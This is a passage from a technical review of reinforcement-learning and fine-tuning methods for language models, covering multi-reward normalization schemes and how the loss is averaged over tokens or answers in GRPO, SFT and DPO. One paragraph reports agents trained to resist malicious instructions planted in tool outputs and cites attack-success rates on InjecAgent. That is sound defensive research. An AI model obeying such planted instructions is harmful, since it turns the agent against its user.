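That step looks too small to cause such a collapse. Each group's standardized rewards already average zero, so the batch mean is zero and the step only divides every advantage by the same number. With weights of 0.5 and uncorrelated rewards, that number is 0.71 if both rewards vary in every group. If correctness varies in 60% of groups and length in 20%, it is 0.45, which makes the advantages 2.2 times larger. Adam largely cancels a steady factor like this. On the 7-billion-parameter tool model, accuracy was also 16 points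 higher with the step than without it. Liu and colleagues report that their runs sometimes failed to converge when they left it out.

The two teams' setups also differ in how the models behaved before and early in training. Nvidia's models already reasoned at length, and before training the smallest one exceeded the limit in 35% to 92% of its answers, depending on the test set. The models of Jiang and colleagues had not been trained to reason at length. Early in training they averaged about 800 tokens per answer and already met the limit more than 90% of the time, so a rare violation would get the extra weight described above from the first step. That could explain the collapse, but normalize-then-sum gives violations the same extra weight and did not collapse. An unstable run or a fault in the implementation is at least as likely an explanation. For instance, code that computes the batch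 mean over tokens would generally get a mean other than zero, and subtracting it would shift every advantage. The paper reports a single figure for each setting and doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

Other groups did not see a collapse. In *CorrGRPO*'s coding experiments, GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRL*, 2026) trained image-captioning models with three continuous rewards, for correct details, coverage and good language. They report that normalizing each reward worked better than plain GRPO. Their largest published gains, such as 13.6 points on one caption benchmark, are measured against the starting models and include the effect of new rewards and a length rule.

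### Gains without a change in balance

DVAO beat sum-then-normalize by 1.2 to 5.6 points in the table. Jiang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that DVAO balances the rewards' variances, which stops the easy length reward from overwhelming accuracy. That can't explain the gain within a group, because the substitution above shows that both methods balance the rewards identically there. The methods differ in the size of each group's update. For two equally weighted rewards with equal spread and correlation ρ, DVAO's advantage is GRPO's multiplied by √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.32 at a correlation of −0.8. If only one reward varies in a group, the two methods give the same advantages. DVAO therefore gives relatively less weight to prompts on which the objectives conflict.

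*CorrGRPO* reports gains on three kinds of task. In coding, it used seven rewards with stated weights from 0.05 for correct syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. The average score over four test sets was 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's, depending on model size. The largest model solved 24.1% of 228 held-out problems, compared with 15.8% under GRPO. That is a difference of 19 problems, while the difference for the smallest model was two. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO lowered GDPO's average slightly, from 48.9% to 48.2%. In tool calling, CorrGRPO got more calls exactly right with all three starting models, by 1.4 to 4.2 points on about 80 test examples and 1.1 to 3.9 points on an outside benchmark.

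The third task is closest to a conflict between alignment objectives. Agents had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions planted in tool outputs, with one point for completing the task and one for resisting the attack. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, the share of successful attacks fell from 8.8%, 13.5% and 13.9% under GRPO to 5.5%, 6.2% and 8.0% under CorrGRPO. On held-out cases from the training environment, the smallest model completed 84.4% of tasks under attack with CorrGRPO, up from 66.9% with GRPO, but successful attacks rose from none to 1.5%. The largest model did slightly worse overall with CorrGRPO than with GRPO.

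Both methods beat GRPO, even though DVAO removes the extra weight on conflicting prompts and CorrGRPO keeps it, so the treatment of conflict is unlikely to explain both results. A simpler possible explanation is that both methods often shrink the advantages. For two unrelated rewards of 0 or 1 that the model earns half the time, DVAO's advantages are 0.71 times GRPO's and CorrGRPO's are half of GRPO's. *CorrGRPO* reports that its models kept more variety in their answers during training and credits this for part of the gain. Smaller updates could also preserve variety, although Adam weakens this explanation too. A comparison with GRPO using scaled-down advantages would test the explanation, but neither paper includes one in its main comparisons. *CorrGRPO*'s main comparisons also omit GRPO without the division, the method most similar to its own.

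### Four failed runs with a search agent

Published experiments favor methods that work, so a record of failures is useful. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent that answers questions by searching. Its total reward combined answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma tried to improve on this combined reward by standardizing each part separately within the group. Verma calls this method GDPO but notes that it is a separate variant from Nvidia's method of the same name.

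None of the four versions beat the original. One failed, one crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and one had learned nothing after about 250 steps. Verma concludes that the accuracy signal was diluted and that standardizing the parts separately makes sense only when they vary independently.

Dilution is plausible, because with five uncorrelated rewards and equal weights, accuracy has an effective weight of 20%. Correlation can reduce it further, since an agent that searches more tends to answer better but also use more effort. Suppose accuracy correlates at +0.5 with grounding and at −0.5 with each of the three rewards that penalize effort. Its covariance with the total is then 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so training no longer rewards accuracy on balance. A larger weight on accuracy, applied after normalization, would counteract this.

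The runs are weak evidence against per-reward normalization in general, because the later versions also changed the rewards, one of them stopped when it ran out of memory, and the successful baseline had a separate mechanism to keep the agent's behavior varied. But the runs do show that equal weights on standardized rewards can be a poor choice when most of the rewards are secondary.

### An accident of units, or little left to learn?

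As with reward model scores, a reward's spread within a group can be small because of its arbitrary units or because the answers are about equally good. MO-GRPO and GDPO divide by the group's standard deviation, which corrects for both.

Ichihara and colleagues ran one experiment that separates the effect of correcting the rewards' units from the effect of normalizing within each group. They computed each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and normalized with those constants throughout training. This corrects the units, but a reward still has little influence on prompts where it hardly varies. The model did not exploit the readability reward, and MO-GRPO, which normalizes within each group, did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than this per-group normalization. However, they report that using constants leads to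 unstable learning because the statistics differ between kinds of text.

In the mathematics experiments, both rewards were already 0 or 1, so there was no difference in scale to correct. Jiang and colleagues found almost no difference there between normalizing the rewards before and after adding them. GDPO's higher scores on AIME suggest that the order can matter, since its normalization could help there only by adjusting to the spread of rewards in each group.

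In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several tasks, sorted the prompts into six equal groups by reward variance, and measured the gradients in each group. The reward gradient grew steadily with the variance, and in the lowest group it carried almost no useful information. The gradient from the KL penalty and from a bonus for varied output was about the same in all six groups, so it dominated where the reward hardly varied. Wang and colleagues connect this to a failure in which the model's reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the question. Dropping the prompts with the least reward variance improved both the reasoning and the results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

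Their analysis covers a single total reward and an advantage that is not divided by the standard deviation, so rewards with a small spread produce a small update. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this protection, and normalizing each reward removes it for every objective separately.

For example, suppose a safety grader makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The answers to one prompt vary in true safety with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the answers to another are all equally safe. Errors then make up about 5% of the combined variance of the raw safety scores from the two prompts. If the algorithm divides each prompt's safety scores by their own standard deviation, errors make up 51%. GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation instead. As long as helpfulness still varies on the second prompt, that standard deviation stays large and the safety errors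 stay small relative to it.

This argument doesn't apply to a length limit or a required format, because an exact checker makes no random errors. The developer may want the extra weight on rare violations of such rules. A leaked password should probably count for more than an answer that runs over a length limit, but if each occurs in one answer out of 16, normalization gives them the same weight.

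DVAO is based on the opposite assumption from MO-GRPO, that high variance indicates a strong learning signal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would give more influence to a reward whose variance comes from noise. The artificial problem with 50 actions has such a reward. A developer can't determine which assumption holds from variance alone, but can check by scoring the same answers twice, because errors change between scorings while real differences mostly stay the same.

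### Were the baselines' weights tuned?

Equal weights set different priorities depending on whether they are applied before or after normalization, so a comparison that uses equal weights for both methods changes the priorities as well as the method. If readability has three times the spread of translation quality, GRPO with equal weights gives the two objectives the same relative weight as normalize-then-sum with weights of 3 to 1. A fair test would tune the weights separately for each method, or vary the weights and compare the full range of outcomes.

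Ichihara and colleagues used equal coefficients throughout and left other weightings to future work. The closest they came to tuning the GRPO baseline was dividing rewards by constants, which is equivalent to choosing raw weights. This nearly matched MO-GRPO, so unsuitable weighting probably explains much of GRPO's poor performance in translation.

Nvidia's main comparisons also used equal weights. In tool calling, this gave the correctness reward six times the range of the format reward, and the experiments do not show how GRPO would have performed with a larger weight on format. The paper varied the length weight for only one of its mathematics models.

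The comparison between CorrGRPO and GRPO avoids this problem because both methods balance the rewards in the same way within a group, whatever the weights. The problem remains in the comparison with GDPO. If the coding weights of 0.05 to 0.60 multiplied the rewards before GDPO normalized them, the normalization cancelled the weights, and correct syntax counted as much as passing every test.

Jiang and colleagues made the most thorough check, training each method with accuracy weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on one mathematics model and one tool-calling model. DVAO offered the best combinations of accuracy and compliance on both tasks, so a different weighting doesn't explain its lead over sum-then-normalize. However, the two methods that normalize each reward before adding gave erratic results as the weights changed, which makes small differences between any of these methods hard to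 trust without repeated runs.

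## Averaging the reinforcement learning loss over tokens or over answers

Reward normalization gives each answer one advantage, which GRPO applies to every token in that answer. The code must then combine thousands of token losses, from answers of very different lengths, into a single number. How it averages them determines how much a long answer counts relative to a short one.

### Four ways to combine the token losses

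Suppose there are G answers, answer i has Tᵢ tokens, and ℓᵢₜ is the loss for token t of answer i. Four formulas are in use:

- Token-mean: (1 / Σᵢ Tᵢ) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- Sequence-mean: (1/G) × Σᵢ [(1/Tᵢ) × Σₜ ℓᵢₜ]
- Sum per answer: (1/G) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- Fixed length: 1/(G × L) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ, where L is a constant such as the maximum answer length

The table applies them to a batch with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900, with L = 2,000.

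| Method | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sequence-mean | 0.005 | 0.00056 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum per answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 450 |
| Fixed length | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Sequence-mean gives both answers the same total weight, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer. The other three methods weight all tokens equally, so the long answer gets nine times the total weight of the short one. Within this batch, those three methods differ only by a constant factor, which Adam mostly cancels.

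Summing the token losses and dividing that sum by a fixed length give proportional results across batches, but token-mean's scale changes with answer length. If the next batch has answers twice as long, token-mean gives each token half the weight. The divisor matters more when the code computes it separately for each prompt, because a token then counts eight times as much on a prompt whose answers average 500 tokens as on one whose answers average 4,000. DAPO's published formula divides by the tokens in one prompt's group of answers, while TRL's version of it divides by the tokens in the whole batch, though both are called token-mean.

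### How dividing by length becomes a preference about length

The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by ∇ log π(y | x), and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the token terms therefore gives the exact gradient of the average reward, and dividing by a fixed length gives a constant multiple of it. Sequence-mean divides each answer's sum by its own length, which has the same effect as replacing the advantage A with A/T. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, each step then raises the average of

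(r − b) / T,

where b is the baseline, held fixed for that step.

For a right answer, r − b is positive, so a shorter answer scores higher. For a wrong answer, r − b is negative, so a longer answer scores higher because the same penalty is spread over more tokens. With the lengths in the table, each token in the long wrong answer gets a ninth of the penalty that a token in the short one gets.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* made this argument in March 2025 about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. The paper argues that GRPO's division by length may have contributed to this growth, though the growth could also reflect more thorough reasoning. It found the same division in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, although PPO's own objective does not include it. Pretraining code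 usually packs text into sequences of equal length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant. The same division introduces a bias in reinforcement learning because answers vary in length.

The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It produced substantially shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but that affects every answer in a group equally, so the change in averaging is the more likely cause of the shorter wrong answers.

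The argument predicts longer wrong answers and shorter right ones, but not necessarily longer answers overall. If length were unrelated to correctness on a given prompt, the two pressures would cancel, because the positive and negative advantages in a group sum to zero. The bias can affect length only to the extent that the model behaves differently in attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail, for example by rambling once it is stuck. Average length would then rise mainly while most answers are wrong.

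*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only their right answers or only their wrong ones. Under sequence-mean, this bias favors short answers when training on right answers alone and long answers when training on wrong ones alone, so length could have caused a difference in accuracy between the two. The paper repeated the experiments with the averaging from Dr. GRPO and found the same trends in accuracy.

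### DAPO's case for counting every token

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *DAPO* in the same month and also rejected sequence-mean, but for a different reason. They were concerned with models that reason at great length. Sequence-mean gives each token in a long answer less weight, so the model learns less from each step of a good answer. It also penalizes each token of a bad long answer, such as one that repeats itself or drifts into gibberish, too little to stop the habit. DAPO therefore averages over tokens.

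DAPO added a series of changes one at a time, which together raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 30% to 50%. The switch to token-mean raised it from 41% to 42%. The paper reports that the switch was more valuable for making training stable and the growth in length healthier.

Hugging Face notes that DAPO's formula reduces the length bias without removing it completely. Some bias remains because the divisor grows with the answer's length. If the 900-token answer in the example grew to 1,900 tokens, every token's weight would fall from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000, so lengthening a wrong answer could still reduce its penalty per token. The effect is large in a group of two answers and negligible when the divisor covers a batch of a thousand.

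### Right and wrong answers of different lengths

Token-mean has a side effect of its own. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, derive it for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of the G answers in a group are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). Multiplied by the number of answers, both sides come to √(k(G − k)), so reinforcement and penalty balance exactly. Token-mean then multiplies each answer's advantage by its length, which turns the totals into

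√(k(G − k)) × T̄₊ for right answers and √(k(G − k)) × T̄₋ for wrong answers,

where T̄₊ and T̄₋ are the average lengths of the right and wrong answers. If wrong answers are three times as long, the total penalty is three times the total reinforcement.

Their remedy, also called Balanced Aggregation, averages the token losses separately over the right and the wrong answers, and weights each average by its share of the answers:

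(k/G) × (token-mean over right answers) + ((G − k)/G) × (token-mean over wrong answers).

A more general version handles graded rewards by replacing the counts with the total advantage on each side. The table shows the signed weights for a group of 16 answers, where the 4 right ones average 500 tokens and the 12 wrong ones average 1,500.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | +0.43 | −0.43 |
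| Token-mean | +0.17 | −0.52 |
| Balanced Aggregation | +0.43 | −0.43 |

Unlike sequence-mean, Balanced Aggregation gives every token in a group's wrong answers the same weight, so a long wrong answer is not penalized less per token than a short one in the same group. But if only one answer in the group is wrong, the two methods weight it identically, and its penalty per token still shrinks as it gets longer. The penalty per token also shrinks when all the wrong answers get longer together. Balanced Aggregation therefore keeps some of the preference for long wrong answers that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticized.

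The imbalance may not be a fault, because the exact gradient of the average reward has it too, since a longer answer contributes more token terms. In the example, adding 0.35 to every advantage would balance the token-mean totals, and adding such a constant doesn't change the expected gradient under token-mean with a large batch. So the imbalance mostly makes each step noisier and does not push the model toward a different goal. This reasoning is weaker when an algorithm reuses the same rollouts for several updates, as many do, because the rollouts then no longer come from the current model.

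Huang and colleagues plot the training loss as further evidence. It drifted well above zero under token-mean and stayed close to zero under the other two methods. But on fresh rollouts the loss is just the negative of the weighted sum of the advantages, which makes it +0.35 for token-mean in the example and 0 for the others. The drift confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it doesn't show that the imbalance did any harm.

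Accuracy is a better test. Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per prompt, and changed only how they averaged the loss. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, in percent, at its peak and at the last step.

| Model and training set | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced Aggregation |
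|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| 7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| 1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation has the highest score in five of the eight comparisons. It leads in 10 of 16 when we include a second measure, which credits a problem if any of eight attempts solves it. Its margins are mostly under a point, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The difference in stability looks more reliable. Between peak and last step, token-mean lost 3.7 points on average, sequence-mean 2.6 and Balanced Aggregation 2.0.

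Huang and colleagues conclude that token-mean works better for the 7B model and sequence-mean for the 1.7B model. They attribute this to answer length. The 7B model's answers varied more in length, which makes equal weight per answer harmful, while the 1.7B model had a larger gap between the lengths of its right and wrong answers, which makes token-mean harmful. Six of the eight comparisons in the table support their conclusion. The exceptions are DAPO-17k, where the 7B model finished higher with sequence-mean, and Polaris, where the 1.7B model had a slightly higher peak with token-mean. With only two models, some difference other than length could easily explain the results.

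### Agents whose runs vary greatly in length

Length varies more when a model works as an agent, because a run may take one tool call or dozens. In *EviRover*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches the web and zooms into images before it locates or counts objects. They switched from token-mean to sequence-mean because of this variation in length, and gave a derivation.

Part of it generalizes the imbalance between reinforcement and penalty to any reward. With N runs of length Lᵢ and advantages that sum to zero, the total positive weight minus the total negative weight under token-mean, before the common divisor, is

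Σᵢ LᵢAᵢ = N × Cov(L, A).

The penalty outweighs the reinforcement whenever longer runs tend to score worse. This can happen even if long runs fail no more often than short ones, as long as they score further below average when they do fail.

The rest concerns concentration. Under token-mean, a few very long runs can supply most of the update. Fan and colleagues measure this by the effective number of runs,

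N_eff = N / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. Suppose seven runs have 1,000 tokens and an eighth has 20,000. The long run gets 74% of the weight, and the effective number of runs falls from eight to 1.8. If that run failed, the step consists mostly of making its tokens less likely, which tends to spread probability over whatever alternatives the model has. Fan and colleagues see no reason why a run should count for more merely because the agent repeated a search.

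Policy-gradient theory gives a reason to weight longer runs more heavily, since every extra token was another decision that led to the outcome. But the exact gradient can be too noisy to be useful with eight runs per prompt, and this is the stronger part of Fan and colleagues' case for sequence-mean. Their derivation leaves out how sequence-mean affects long runs. If a 20,000-token run fails, each of its tokens gets a twentieth of the penalty that a token in a failed 1,000-token run would get, so an agent that loops until it hits its limit learns slowly to stop. EviRover improved on its starting model by 30 points on average on the paper's own benchmark, but Fan and colleagues did not train a version with token-mean, so we can't tell how much the averaging contributed.

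### Controlled comparisons

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, did compare the two on agents. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks, with token-mean as the baseline, and changed only the averaging:

| Task | Token-mean | Sequence-mean |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores in a text world | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 57.7% | 51.3% |
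| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME, with tools | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 30.8% | 21.6% |

The AIME rows count a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The average over all the paper's scores fell from 46.2 to 39.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that sequence-mean does badly where lengths vary most, as they did in mathematics. That fits the AIME results but doesn't explain the 15-point drop in Sokoban. They conclude that the averaging has limited effect, although the 15% fall in the average is larger than the 13% gain from a clipping method they call critical.

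These experiments don't test Fan and colleagues' proposal, though the results seem to contradict it. Fan and colleagues want each whole run to count once. Wang and colleagues cut each run into single turns before computing the loss, so sequence-mean gives every turn the same weight, and a run of 30 turns still counts 30 times as much as a run of one turn.

For mathematics without tools, which average works better depends on the starting model. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy and hard problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. One version was only pretrained, and the other had been further trained to follow instructions and reason. Starting from the pretrained version, token-mean learned faster, peaked higher and was more robust, especially on hard problems. Starting from the further-trained version,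 sequence-mean learned faster and reached higher final accuracy on most datasets. Liu and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of figures.

They suggest that a model with stable reasoning doesn't need equal weight on every token and may be harmed by it. Huang and colleagues' explanation by length could also apply, but the curves for this comparison show only accuracy, not length. The further-trained models also had little to gain. Their accuracy rose by only about two points in the baseline runs, so the ranking of the two methods on these models rests on small differences.

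In a larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared a third option, equal weight for every prompt, with equal weight for every answer and equal weight for every token in the batch. They fitted curves to estimate the accuracy that each choice would approach with more computation. Equal weight per prompt had the highest estimate, and they adopted it in their recipe, ScaleRL. The result favors weighting tokens equally across answers to the same prompt (token-mean), while keeping prompts with long answers from dominating the batch.

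These experiments don't support one rule for every model. The choice can change accuracy by a fraction of a point or by more than 20 points. The largest effects come from a single study of agents, whose training is often unstable. In the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, the methods always differ by less than four points.

### What the libraries do by default

TRL and verl, two widely used open-source libraries, now default to token-mean. In TRL's documentation from around version 1.6, the default loss type is "dapo", which divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. The "grpo" setting gives sequence-mean, and Hugging Face advises against it because of the length bias. A third setting, "dr_grpo", divides by the maximum answer length. For verl, which many research groups use for large training runs, *Trainer Interface* (2025) lists "token-mean" as the default and also describes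 a mode that sums each answer's losses and divides by a fixed factor. If the developer doesn't set that factor, verl uses the width of the padded batch. The documentation recommends setting a constant to keep the scale consistent throughout training.

As a result, readers can no longer tell from the name GRPO how the loss is averaged. The original algorithm used sequence-mean, but the baseline that Wang and colleagues call GRPO uses token-mean. Huang and colleagues list Dr. GRPO as a token-mean method, although TRL's version divides by a constant. A developer who tries to reproduce a published result with the same stated weights but a different library version may be training with a different balance between objectives.

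### From answers to objectives

The averaging method also affects how much weight each objective gets when different objectives depend on answers of different lengths. In the earlier example, the 100-token answer could be a refusal with an advantage of +1 for safety, and the 900-token answer an explanation with an advantage of +1 for helpfulness. Sequence-mean then gives each objective half the total weight. Token-mean gives safety 10% and helpfulness 90%, even though the rewards, stated weights and normalization are the same.

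These shares are only a rough guide to the effect on the model, because the gradients of an answer's tokens partly cancel. If the gradients all point the same way, the long answer moves the parameters nine times as far as the short one under token-mean and equally far under sequence-mean. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the length. The long answer then moves the parameters three times as far under token-mean and a third as far under sequence-mean, so neither method gives the two answers equal influence.

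The balance also shifts during training. If explanations grow from 900 to 8,100 tokens while refusals stay at 100, safety's share under token-mean falls from 10% to 1.2%. A developer could offset the initial difference by making safety's stated weight nine times as large, but that correction would be wrong as soon as the lengths changed. Averaging by prompt helps if the objectives apply to different prompts, such as dangerous requests with short answers and coding tasks with long ones, but not if short and long answers compete on the same prompt.

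Sequence-mean creates the opposite problem for an objective that only long answers can fail, such as a 4,000-token limit. Each token of an 8,000-token answer gets a sixteenth of the penalty that a token in a 500-token answer would get for the same advantage. Averaging by answer therefore weakens the per-token penalty on answers that break the limit, relative to shorter answers.

The effect of averaging is clearest for choices that a model makes in its first few tokens. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small reasoning model to begin each answer with a token that selects almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. Under sequence-mean, this token would have 40 times as much weight in a 200-token answer as in an 8,000-token one, so the model would learn much more from its brief attempts than from its long ones. Kassenaar and colleagues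 chose token-mean to avoid this bias against the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. On a standard mathematics test, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, and its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the original.

Refusals resemble this case because the opening words usually determine whether the model will help. Sequence-mean averaging would give each token in a short refusal more weight than each token in a long answer. This would not necessarily make the model refuse more often overall, because it would also increase the per-token penalty for needless refusals.

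None of the experiments described here measured how the averaging shifts the balance between objectives. The controlled comparisons report only accuracy or task success, and Kassenaar and colleagues did not run their method with sequence-mean. A direct test would train the same model on a safety reward and a helpfulness reward with fixed stated weights, change only the averaging, and track both rewards and the lengths of the answers that earn them.

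## Averaging in fine-tuning, preference training and split batches

The choice between averaging over tokens and averaging over answers also arises in training without rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. SFT has no advantage values to raise or lower an answer's weight, so the balance between examples depends on the data mix and the averaging.

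### A short refusal and a long helpful answer

Suppose a batch contains a 20-token refusal of a dangerous request and a 400-token answer to an ordinary one. Token-mean gives the refusal 20/420 of the weight, about 5%, and sequence-mean gives it 50%. In a more typical dataset, where 5% of the examples are 20-token refusals and the rest are 400-token answers, the refusals get 0.26% of the weight under token-mean and 5% under sequence-mean.

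Even a small share of refusals in the training data may be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples, and the model often answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. Refusals and helpful answers respond to different prompts, so they compete less than two answers to the same prompt would. Refusals are also formulaic, and once the model predicts their wording well, their gradient is close to zero under either average. The weights probably matter more for prompts that look alike, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process.

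The two averages also give different losses for the same model. If the refusal has a loss of 2 per token and the helpful answer a loss of 1, the token-mean is 1.05 and the sequence-mean 1.50. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, prove the general relation for spans of text. For whole answers it reads

token-mean − sequence-mean = Cov(length, loss per token) / average length.

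Token-mean is lower whenever short answers are harder per token, so a low training loss can hide poorly learned refusals.

Heimann and Jacob also tested how weights within a response affect what a model learns. In their legal dataset, citations took up 81% of the loss weight and the answers to the legal questions 5%. They gave the answer, the citation and the surrounding prose a third of the weight each. A model with 9 billion parameters then scored 0.76 at telling "yes" jurisdictions from "no" jurisdictions, compared with 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It recalled about 98% of the citations either way. When trained on the answers alone, the model scored 0.77, but its citation recall fell to 38%, below the untrained model's 58%.

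A second experiment measured safety. Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned a small chat model on school mathematics problems, where the final answer makes up 5% of the tokens and the worked solution the rest. They then changed only the weights. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Weight on the final answer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
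| Before fine-tuning | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% (token-mean) | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| About 80% | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

The training data contained no refusals, so the experiment measures how much fine-tuning erodes an existing behavior. Weighting the solution and the answer equally preserved about a third of the refusals of harmful requests that ordinary fine-tuning lost. The model may simply have learned less and stayed closer to its starting point, since refusals of harmless requests also rose and accuracy fell. Heimann and Jacob argue against this because the gap between the two refusal rates widened, from 73.7 points to 75.5 and then 77.9. The first increase is small compared with the variation between runs. Stopping an ordinary run early, at the same mathematics accuracy, would be a useful control.

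*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a production model with 120 billion parameters, says that fine-tuning in a single stage markedly worsened performance on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Nvidia switched to two stages, the first with token-mean to teach reasoning and the second with sequence-mean to keep long outputs from dominating the loss. This restored performance on the short-output tasks and preserved the reasoning. However, the second stage also added longer training examples and halved the batch size, so the change in averaging may not explain all of the improvement.

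A third option is to average by task. *MusTBench* (2026) trains models on music questions whose answers range from a single letter to a long description. It averages within each answer, then within each question type, then across types. This also prevents a type with many examples from dominating.

Other developers prefer equal weight for every token. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, found that this generally performed better on its early data mixtures. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), which uses the same training code, calls this weighting "length-equitable" because each example contributes in proportion to its length. The *MusTBench* method instead aims to keep an example's length from determining how much it contributes.

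### Summed log-probabilities in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log sigmoid(β × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]), where s(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

The score s measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. The *margin* is β times the difference between the scores. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, s tends to be larger in magnitude for longer answers.

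Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The scores are 8 and 2, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.6. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44, even though every token's log-probability rose by the same amount. If the longer answer had been rejected, the same change would give a margin of −0.6 and raise the loss. So if people tend to choose longer answers, the model can lower its loss partly by exploiting length.

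Length-normalized DPO divides each score by the number of tokens in the answer, which makes the margin in the example zero. In the gradient, each token of the 100-token answer now counts four times as much as each token of the 400-token one. Summing still has a theoretical advantage, because DPO's derivation from the KL-penalized reward objective uses the probability of the whole answer, so averaging optimizes a different objective.

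The two versions need different values of β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts between them by multiplying the summed version's β by the typical answer length in the training data. If that length is 300 tokens, a β of 0.05 becomes 15. The conversion is exact only when both answers in a pair have the typical length. A comparison that adds length normalization but keeps the old β therefore changes the overall scale of the margin as well as the length weighting.

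Early comparisons disagreed about whether length normalization improves DPO. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a method that uses the average log-probability as the reward and needs no reference model. It also reported that adding length normalization to ordinary DPO didn't help consistently, with a significant gain only when the preference data had a strong length bias. *Tulu 3* found that length-normalized DPO worked better than the alternatives it tried, including SimPO.

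Many developers have since followed *Tulu 3* in using length-normalized DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adopted it on *Tulu 3*'s recommendation, with β = 5 for seven models and 0.5 for an eighth. The paper also calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", but the standard loss is not. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, also uses β = 5 and averages so that the margin doesn't partly reflect length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits the method with more concise answers and more stable training, citing Ahrabian and colleagues.

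Other recent results are less favorable. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalization to its own method significantly hurt performance on two chat benchmarks, and noted that normalization effectively reduces β. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) cites a study by Li that compared 20 DPO variants and found that none outperformed the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

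Other ways of correcting for length can overshoot or fail. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several on human preference data. R-DPO, which penalizes length directly, removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO adds, but the model then favored the shorter answer in a pair. SamPO, which samples equal numbers of tokens from the two answers before comparing them, produced longer answers than DPO did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores ranked the methods in order of answer length, so they do not separate improvements in quality from changes in length. The evidence supports averaging when the preference data favor long answers, but not as a general improvement.

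### A preference loss with a supervised term

DPO only needs the chosen answer to gain on the rejected one, so both can become less likely. Developers often add a supervised term that keeps the chosen answer likely:

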